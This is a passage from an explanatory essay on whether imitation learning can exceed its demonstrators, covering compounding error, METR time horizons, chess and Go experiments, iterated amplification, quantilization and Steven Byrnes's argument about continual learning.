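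Adding noise that is the same in every state doesn't prevent the exponential growth in errors, but roboticists already use methods that can. One is action chunking, where the network predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before looking again. Another is a diffusion model, which chooses actions at random in a way that can vary with the state. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the exponential growth, much as the car would benefit if the recorded driver had wandered about the lane. In some unstable systems, though, no method that learns only by watching can prevent it.

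These results are also worst cases. Foster's walking figure had continuous actions too, yet its imitators had no trouble with longer runs. Compounding error is even less of a problem for a language model, because it chooses from a finite list of tokens and can match a writer's choice exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues note that in such discrete problems, compounding error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Their exponential result, though a serious concern for robots, therefore doesn't apply to text.

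### When a model treats its own guesses as evidence

A different problem arises when the demonstrator knows something the imitator can't see, as people who write text usually do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half.

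They also simulated a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine, so the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, so the imitator also multiplies the odds by six, and they double after a loss.

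In two of the three runs Ortega's team published, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two, it chose the same losing machine at least seventeen times in a row. When the team had the model treat only the payouts as evidence, and not its own choices, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

The same can happen when a model answers the question about the dripping tap. Someone who writes "the washer has perished" on a plumbing forum has usually looked at the tap. A model may write those words as a guess, but once they are in its context window, the most likely continuation is what someone who had looked would write next. The model then gives confident instructions based on its guess.

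More training text doesn't solve this because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, the bias remains even if the network predicts the demonstrator perfectly. Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done, the same kind of help that DAgger requires. They expect the bias to be small when observations soon reveal what the expert knew. If a model writes a program and runs it, for example, any error message comes from the computer rather than the model.

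### Does the chance of a correct answer fall exponentially?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has used compounding error to argue that models which write one token at a time can't be reliable over long answers. If each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of $T$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

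With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this gives 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every token, and that the model can never correct one. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 5% chance per token of correcting the error. The chance that it is off track at any given moment then levels off at $0.001/(0.001+0.05)$, or about 2%, however long it continues. People also often make mistakes in long pieces of work, and finish them because they go back and fix the mistakes.

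Even if both assumptions held, the formula wouldn't set a fixed limit on output length. The chance of success falls to one half after about $0.69/\varepsilon$ tokens, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how that length has changed. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information,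 recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

These tasks are a fair test of compounding error. A typical long one is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, and METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A falling $\varepsilon$ could by itself explain the growth in horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. LeCun's formula doesn't account for adapting to mistakes.

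METR's results also suggest that error rates vary from task to task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task of that length, it would succeed all six times on only about one in 64. Many failures that look like random errors accumulating over a long task may instead happen because the model lacks a particular ability the task requires.

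The horizons are a weaker guide to ordinary work than they seem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the human times are for someone new to the project. A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept, and METR can't yet measure the horizon at 99%. In May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

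In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. Even so, models now complete tasks that take thousands of tokens often enough to refute the idea that LLMs must fail at long answers.

Models that can work over long horizons don't show that imitation alone is enough, because they have also had RL. During RL a model continues from its own earlier output, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Pretraining on other people's text gives it much less opportunity to learn this. For imitation alone to be enough, a base model would have to keep itself on track without RL, and for a society of geniuses in a sealed datacentre it would have to do so for years.

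## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it copies

A base model that could stay on track for years would still be copying people, and to found new sciences it would have to surpass the people who wrote its training text. Standard accounts of imitation learning don't claim that it can do this. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), designers don't generally intend an imitator to outperform its expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the quality of the demonstrations limits performance even when the imitation is perfect.

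Imitators have outperformed their demonstrators in experiments. They can do this in several ways, only some of which give the imitator anything its demonstrators didn't collectively have.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

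$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all got their answer from the same unreliable textbook, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right 60% of the time no matter how many people vote.

A model that imitates a crowd can reproduce the effect of this kind of vote by itself. If 60% of people answer "yes", a well-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, can sharpen these probabilities when actions are sampled from the model. Each action is drawn with a probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, "yes" comes up 98% of the time, and near zero the most popular answer is almost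 always chosen.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this by training transformers on chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves, written as text, and the result of each game. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third didn't surpass its players. On scales like this, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three games in four.

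This result depends on the low temperature. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 plays like their average, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most common move, which helps if the players' errors differ. A weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the good move is still the most common. In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

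Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because the players it copied made errors that were too similar. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who does. Their data fit this explanation. The choice of moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000, less in those of players up to 1300, and least in those of players up to 1500. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

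Shared errors can make a low temperature harmful. If 60% of people believe a myth and the rest know better, a model that copies them gives the right answer 40% of the time at temperature 1 but repeats the myth every time near zero. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert, since at least one of the people it copies must already play the good move.

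### Combining what different people know

The proof about averages assumes that all demonstrators are equally likely to speak up, and on the internet they aren't. Take a plumber who answers 90% of questions about taps correctly but only 30% of questions about leases, and a lawyer with the opposite scores. On an even mix of questions, each gets 60%. If each writes half the answers on both subjects, a model that copies them at temperature 1 also gets 60%. But if the plumber writes 90% of the answers about taps and the lawyer 90% of those about leases, the model gets

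$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

on both subjects, which beats the plumber and the lawyer without any change of temperature.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection" and studied it with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. A model trained on enough experts who each knew only 1% of the facts still answered almost every question correctly, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. In a separate test of averaging, each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but a model trained on a hundred of them got more than 80%. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives while their right ones agreed, so the right answer could be the most common without being a majority.

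Both tests used questions that some expert could answer, but Abreu and colleagues also tried questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, so neither could say where the company's founder was born. A model with a billion parameters learned all the single facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required combining facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a crude method that guesses based on which names tend to occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

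This is a modest kind of new knowledge. Nobody knew the answer, but it followed in two steps from things people had written down. Since human knowledge is split among millions of specialists, there may be many such answers to find, and much larger models may find them more reliably. Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover what they call skill discovery, in which a model learns skills that none of the demonstrators had. A new science would need such skills.

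### Copying a stronger source

An imitator can copy a machine instead of people. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from ten million human games on Lichess and ignored the moves the humans chose. They had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a transformer to reproduce these estimates, and a program then played whichever move the transformer rated highest.

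Stockfish makes its estimates by searching through possible continuations. The transformer doesn't search, yet it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that nobody has played before. It had learned to approximate the results of a search well.

The transformer was still weaker than its source, Stockfish. Against other programs it rated 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move rated 2713. The transformer also needed Stockfish's help when its top five moves all looked almost certain to win. It tended to switch between winning plans in these positions, so Stockfish confirmed the assessment and chose among those moves. According to the paper, a method like this needs a strong source and is unlikely to do much better than that source.

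A system trained to imitate Stockfish can play chess far better than most people, but that doesn't explain where Stockfish got its skill. Stockfish's skill comes partly from imitation and partly from search. It judges positions with a small network, which its developers trained on the estimates of an earlier version, and that version relied on rules of thumb from human players. When it searches, it tries out moves, works out what would follow under the rules of chess and prefers the moves that turn out well, so it can find good moves that no one has demonstrated.

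### Learning without human games

The game of Go offers a more direct comparison between starting from human play and starting without it. DeepMind first trained the networks of its program AlphaGo to imitate the play in human experts' games, then improved them by having the program play against itself (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

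Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules and a network with random weights. For each position, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. The program then looks ahead, running 1,600 simulations that concentrate on the moves the network favours. This search yields improved probabilities $\pi_a$, from which the program picks its move. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training minimises

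$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

The second term is the loss that imitation learning uses. Here the demonstrator is the program itself after searching ahead. Once the network has learned to match the search, the next search starts from better guesses and produces better moves to copy. The first term ties this process to an outside result by training the network's estimates to match who actually won.

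After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method but also learned from human games and hand-chosen features of the board, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

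Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict expert moves. It was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and always predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations they had not known. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought the result suggested that AIs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that depend on human expertise.

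A Go program doesn't need human examples, and it can find good moves that people missed over thousands of years of play. But Go has properties that few other activities share. The rules determine the position after each move, so the program can simulate any sequence of moves without error. Every game ends with a clear winner. The program can also always play against a copy of itself, which is equally strong, so it keeps learning from the games as it improves.

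A system meant to invent new fields would lack the simulator and the rule for deciding the winner that AlphaGo Zero had. No simulator can give the result of an experiment in a science that doesn't exist yet, and no rule determines which of two philosophical theories has won. Mathematics comes closer when a computer can check the proofs, as does programming when tests can check the code, but somebody still has to decide which theorems or programs are worth having. AlphaGo Zero therefore doesn't show that learning from scratch would work in open domains, though it does show that a loss borrowed from imitation learning doesn't limit skill as long as something keeps improving the demonstrator.

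### More time and more copies

In Go, search improves the demonstrator. For other tasks, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using people helped by AI assistants as demonstrators. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this method iterated amplification. It builds training examples for hard problems from solutions to easier ones and needs no external reward.

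*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the version that relies most directly on imitation. Let $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ stand for a human who answers questions with a model $M$ to consult. Developers train a new model to imitate this human's answers, let the human consult the new model instead, and repeat:

$$M_{k+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_k).$$

Suppose the human has time to add only two numbers, and $M_1$ has learned to do the same. To add four numbers, the human gives two to each of two copies of $M_1$ and adds their answers. $M_2$ learns to produce the final answer directly, so it can add four numbers. $M_3$ can add eight and $M_{20}$ more than a million, though no human did more than split a list and add two numbers. For a harder task, such as judging whether a drug trial supports its conclusion, one copy might check the statistics while others read earlier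 trials, and the human would combine their findings.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method in algorithmic environments and found that it could learn complex behaviours efficiently. Like the addition example, those tasks divide neatly into parts. But a researcher stuck on a problem often doesn't know what the parts are, and finding a useful way to divide it may take most of the effort.

Mistakes also compound, as in LeCun's formula for long answers. If each round of training introduces a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer, and any wrong answer spoils the total, $M_{10}$ adds its 1,024 numbers correctly only about 36% of the time. The human could ask several copies each question and use the most common answer. This corrects random slips, but copies of one model are likely to share any misunderstanding.

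Even if all this works, the result might only be human thinking in large quantities. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that schemes that imitate human reasoning can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence", which thinks as people do but faster, and not "quality-superintelligence", which thinks better than any person. This is a smaller drawback for AGI than it sounds, because human societies also got where they are with ordinary minds and a lot of time. A thousand accurate copies of a good physicist, each working at a hundred times her speed, would do in a year what would take her a hundred thousand years. But she also learns as she works, which a model trained on her finished answers might not do.

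### Picking the best of what people might do

Another approach takes many samples from an imitator and selects among them. The simplest rule is to keep the sample that scores highest on some measure of success, but this is risky if the measure leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed a milder rule called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the actions an imitator might take by their expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely the imitator was to take it.

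Say an imitator of fund managers produces 1,000 equally likely trading plans, and one of them would make the most money by crashing the market. Someone who follows the imitator has a one in 1,000 chance of picking that plan. An optimiser always picks it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses at random from the ten most profitable plans, so it has a one in ten chance of picking it.

That is 100 times the original risk, and with $q = 0.01$ it can't be higher. If the imitator takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most $D(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

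$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{imitator}}[c].$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, as long as the imitator seldom causes it. Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how much more likely any action may become. Setting $q = 1$ gives plain imitation, and shrinking $q$ towards zero gives an optimiser restricted to actions the imitator might take.

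The guarantee covers one decision. A system that quantilizes ten decisions in a row with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it would be under plain imitation. Choosing once among whole plans is therefore safer. *When to use quantilization* adds that the rule makes sense only if an action's hidden effects can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If hidden harms were limited, one might as well optimise the score. If hidden effects could be very good or very bad, only plain imitation would keep the expected loss bounded.

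Suppose the quality of the imitator's plans follows a bell curve, and plans are selected by a score that measures quality accurately. The best 0.1% of plans are on average 3.4 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best millionth are 5.0 standard deviations better. Selecting the best millionth instead of the best 0.1% therefore adds 1.6 standard deviations, but it makes the bound on harm a thousand times weaker and, if plans are found by sampling, takes about a thousand times as many attempts.

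Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, and Steven Byrnes have debated whether a quantilizer would be capable enough to be useful. Kosoy argued that an AI only needs to be somewhat more capable than people, since it could then find any solution that people would have found. She said that an imitator is already as capable as the people it copies, and that quantilization should make it considerably more capable. In her view, a quantilizer can also choose actions it hasn't seen, as long as it confidently predicts that a human could take them with sufficient probability.

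Byrnes expected such a system to reach a limit. He wanted an AI that could, for example, find a new way to think about the alignment problem. People do this by trying out one line of thought after another, and each attempt changes what they know and what they try next. The imitator sees only what the person types. To follow the person to a new idea, it would have to infer thousands of these changes, each building on the last, from very little evidence. Kosoy answered that almost everything in the world has parts that a learner can't observe directly, and that she expected a powerful AI to handle this case too.

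Their disagreement is mainly about how the imitator would be built. Kosoy was working out what an AI should be able to do, and left finding an algorithm to other research. She took human brains and deep learning as evidence that such algorithms exist. Byrnes thought a system might have to explore ideas in pursuit of a goal before it could predict people that well, in which case the difficult and dangerous part would come before any quantilizing.

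The arithmetic supports Byrnes on one point. If a mathematician has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a certain proof in an afternoon, a perfect imitator of her afternoon needs about a billion separate attempts to produce it. The mathematician herself might well find it in ten years, because what she learned each afternoon would change what she tried the next.

### Where new knowledge comes in

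Recent systems that outperform their demonstrators often do so by experimenting. Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combined imitation with incentives to try actions the system was uncertain about and to explore situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Their system outperformed its demonstrators on Atari games and simulated physical control tasks, and needed fewer demonstrations than earlier work. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* adds reinforcement learning to imitation so that a system can outperform its expert, but warns that exhaustive exploration can take millions of interactions before a system performs acceptably.

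Language models can learn from their own attempts without exploring on that scale. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), models worked through spreadsheet tasks with a guide that people had written, then used records of their attempts to extend it. GPT-5.5 and a smaller model, Gemma 4, both did better with the extended guides, including ones that a third model had extended. For mathematics, a model wrote a guide from scratch using 400 practice problems, and the guide helped on competition problems from a different source. Lessons from failed attempts gave the most reliable gains. All these models had extensive post-training, so the result is only weak evidence about pure imitators, but it does show that models can improve on human instructions by learning from their failures.

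Each of these systems got some of its information from outside the demonstrations, by observing how a game responded to an untried move or whether an attempt at a problem had failed. AlphaGo Zero got all of its information this way. A system can use such feedback to learn something that none of its demonstrators knew. Voting and skill selection lack this feedback, so they can only gather skill that is already spread across a crowd. Training on an engine's estimates passes on what the engine worked out. Combining facts from different specialists can produce answers that nobody had, but only if existing knowledge already implies them.

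Amplification and quantilization could go further. A quantilizer might pick out an idea that a person could have had but probably never would, provided good ideas get high scores. A large group of copies could make discoveries as a research institute does, with each project building on the last. To keep this up for a hundred years, the copies would have to absorb the group's discoveries and get better at using them, as new generations of scientists do.

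## Whether the process of learning can itself be imitated

In a 2026 post, Steven Byrnes argues that an imitator can't copy open-ended continual learning, which goes on without limit, builds new concepts on earlier ones and needs no demonstrations of the result. A physicist, for example, accumulates notes over twenty years of work, but her brain also changes, so that she understands at a glance things that meant nothing to her as a student. Byrnes thinks a model trained on people's writing can reproduce what they knew but won't go on learning as they would have.

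### Watching a network learn Breakout

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. For each screen $s$ and each possible move $a$, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total score to expect from then on. Once a move has led to a reward $r$ and a new screen $s'$, training pushes the estimate towards

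$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later points count for a little less. Suppose the network expected 3 points after moving left, but the move broke a brick worth 1 point and the network now expects 4 more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 4.96, so training changes the weights to raise the estimate. The next estimate then comes from the changed weights. After millions of these updates, a network that began by moving at random plays well, although nobody has shown it how.

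Now suppose a transformer is trained on a record of the deep Q network's learning, from its first random moves to the last recorded game, to predict each move from what came before. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes readily accepts that it could copy how the deep Q network played at a given stage. But with another ten million moves of training, the deep Q network would have kept improving and found strategies that appear nowhere in the record. He doesn't think the frozen transformer would find them.

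The deep Q network stores what it learns in its weights. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the deep Q network's weights using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context. Byrnes grants that Solomonoff induction would manage this, because the programs it searches include the real deep Q network. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set for whatever makes a forward pass, one run through the transformer's layers, most like the deep Q network, and the closest match may not be a learning algorithm.

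Engineers could try to search through learning algorithms instead. But they can only test a large-scale learning algorithm by running it, and Byrnes thinks that running enough of them to find the right one would take far too much computation. He says that even ambitious searches have covered a space of only about 100 bits, which is tiny compared with the source code of a learning algorithm. In his view, the only practical way to find out what millions of updates produce is to carry them out. Anyone who writes code to do that is running the learning algorithm itself and is no longer doing imitation learning.

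Byrnes imagines that Joe spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks LLMs are good at imitating Joe before or after the month, but not at imitating how he learns during it. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who spent such a month would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject well enough to develop one that nobody has written about.

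Byrnes's claim is narrow. He allows that future LLMs might match whatever a datacentre full of human geniuses could do in one minute, because people hardly form new concepts that quickly.

### How many steps fit into a forward pass

Some commenters thought Byrnes had found a limit of transformers rather than of imitation. Their argument concerns serial depth, the number of steps a network can take when each step depends on the result of the last.

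In a transformer with 100 layers, the first layer works only from the tokens. Each later layer can use what the layers below it computed, at the same position in the text or any earlier one. Results pass only upward, so if layer 60 computes something while the model processes page 3, layers 1 to 60 can't use it on page 4. A longer text allows more computation in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent steps stays at about 100.

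Writing lengthens the chain, because the token that comes out at the top goes back in at the bottom. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can carry out up to about $L \times T$ steps in a row, which is a million for 100 layers and 10,000 tokens. But each return to the bottom layer has to pass through a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits},$$

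while the activations at each layer consist of thousands of numbers.

That is very little compared with what a learning network retains. A small network with a million weights of 16 bits each holds 16 million bits. Writing out all the weights once would take about a million tokens, and writing them out after each of a million updates would take about a trillion. A model that keeps its learning in notes therefore needs a far more compact account of what it has learned. Some learning can be stated briefly, as when a plumber works out that a perished washer is causing a drip. What someone learns in twenty years of physics is much harder to compress, since otherwise students wouldn't need most of their coursework.

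Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that a transformer layer can carry out the equivalent of one step of gradient descent on a simple linear model, using the examples in the context window as training data, and that several layers can carry out several steps. Byrnes cites this as the kind of short learning process that in-context learning can imitate. One commenter concluded more generally that a transformer $D$ layers deep can perform at most on the order of $D$ steps of gradient descent in a forward pass, however long its context and whether its weights come from imitation, RL or any other source.

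If the commenter is right, the title of Byrnes's post is misleading, because RL wouldn't remove the limit but a different architecture might. A recurrent network, for example, passes a block of numbers called a hidden state from each token to the next, so the information it carries forward isn't limited to one token. Byrnes accepts that a hidden state of a billion numbers could in principle act as a billion weights, with the network's own computations updating them as gradient descent would. But he strongly doubts, without offering a proof, that training would ever find such a solution, or that it would run without being many orders of magnitude slower.

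### A textbook the model has never seen

In another thought experiment that Byrnes often uses, engineers train an LLM on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail.

His reason is that the subject's concepts are explained in terms of each other. A textbook might say that an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know what vectors and matrices are. The model has one forward pass to make sense of the books before it writes the first word of its notes. For the second word it starts again with the same weights, so its own notes are as obscure to it as the books were. A human student would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she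 studied, so a sentence that baffled her at first would later make sense. If she could send her finished notes back to the day she began, she would still have to study to understand them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new concept takes ten layers to understand once the model understands its prerequisites. A model with 100 layers can then get through a chain of ten concepts in one pass. That might be just enough to reach eigenvectors, but not a theorem twenty concepts deep.

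One commenter replied that notes in the context window can serve much the same purpose as updated weights. As a model reads, it stores the vectors each layer computes for each token and can use them at every later token. Suppose it works out what a matrix does and writes a clear explanation. Its early layers might turn that explanation into a usable representation of the concept by the final full stop. In the invented example, a good note could make the tenth concept available after ten layers instead of a hundred, leaving ninety layers for the next nine concepts.

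Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, so the notes only make the textbook longer. He doesn't believe that any text could explain eigenvectors, in a single forward pass, to a model that hadn't been trained on linear algebra. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this and that pretraining might never produce the necessary circuitry, but argued that RL could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several and detect when one hasn't helped. This argument supports the foundation claim but gives little support to the pure claim, which excludes RL.

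The sealed datacentre raises the same problem on a larger scale. After a hundred years, its inhabitants would be working in sciences that were entirely absent from their pretraining. Byrnes mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has mused about achieving continual learning through longer context windows. Byrnes thinks an LLM could not cope with a context window full of unfamiliar sciences, and he says people would fail too if they had to rely on notes alone. If a long line of capable adults who had never heard of linear algebra each worked on it for one hour and then passed their notes to the next, none of them would get far enough into the subject to add anything to it.

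Another commenter pointed out that someone could have made the same argument ten years ago against models imitating an expert for eight hours, since an expert working on unfamiliar software has to learn how its parts fit together. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning new concepts. He says someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such a job by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but this reply makes his view hard to test on ordinary models, because one can always say that the concepts a model used must have been somewhere in its training data. A fair test needs a subject known to be missing from that data.

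### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, but several groups have trained models only on old text. Telling a modern model to pretend it lives in 1930 isn't enough, because this doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

One of the largest such models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. To test whether a model trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program, they showed a series of models like it some example Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change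 to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, did far better. This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but it is weak evidence so far because the old-text models saw sample programs rather than a textbook that explained them. They were also small by current standards and had learned from badly scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on the output of conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also report that the programming results improve slowly but steadily with scale.

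A test of discovery would be more informative. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest testing talkie on inventions and papers that appeared after its cut-off, such as a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they give no results. They did measure how well the model predicts short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its loss rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. However, a model could do well on this test by forecasting events, without inventing anything.

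Other work in this area has different aims. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens, and used 2,344 historical events to check that it knew about its own time but not later ones. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. Researchers who want to test discovery may therefore need much larger historical models.

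They will also have to keep later knowledge out. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany even though its makers filtered the training text. Such facts can get in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books, among other ways. If a model like this produced general relativity, someone would have to rule out that the theory had appeared in its training text. Even a genuine rediscovery would be a single step from the physics of 1911, while the sealed datacentre would need many steps, each building on the ones before.

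### Extending AlphaZero's record

Byrnes had already argued about this in 2025 with Cole Wyeth, who was proposing a safety plan based on imitating people. Wyeth said that because humans learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes replied that one could say the same about AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Like its predecessor, AlphaZero learns by searching, playing itself and updating its weights, over millions of games. Byrnes didn't believe that an ordinary network could pick up this whole process from recordings. He said that one has to build AlphaZero, or something very like it, to get something that learns as AlphaZero does.

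Byrnes turned this into a test. AlphaZero would learn chess from nothing until it reached a grandmaster's rating of 2500. A transformer would get records of every stage of that climb, then have to continue the improvement on its own, with no weight updates and no practice games, until it played at 3500. That 1,000-point gap is large enough that the higher-rated player should take about 99.7% of the points in games between the two. Byrnes felt very sure that the transformer couldn't close it. He thinks people go through the same kind of process when they spend years moving from a confused idea of a subject to a deep understanding.

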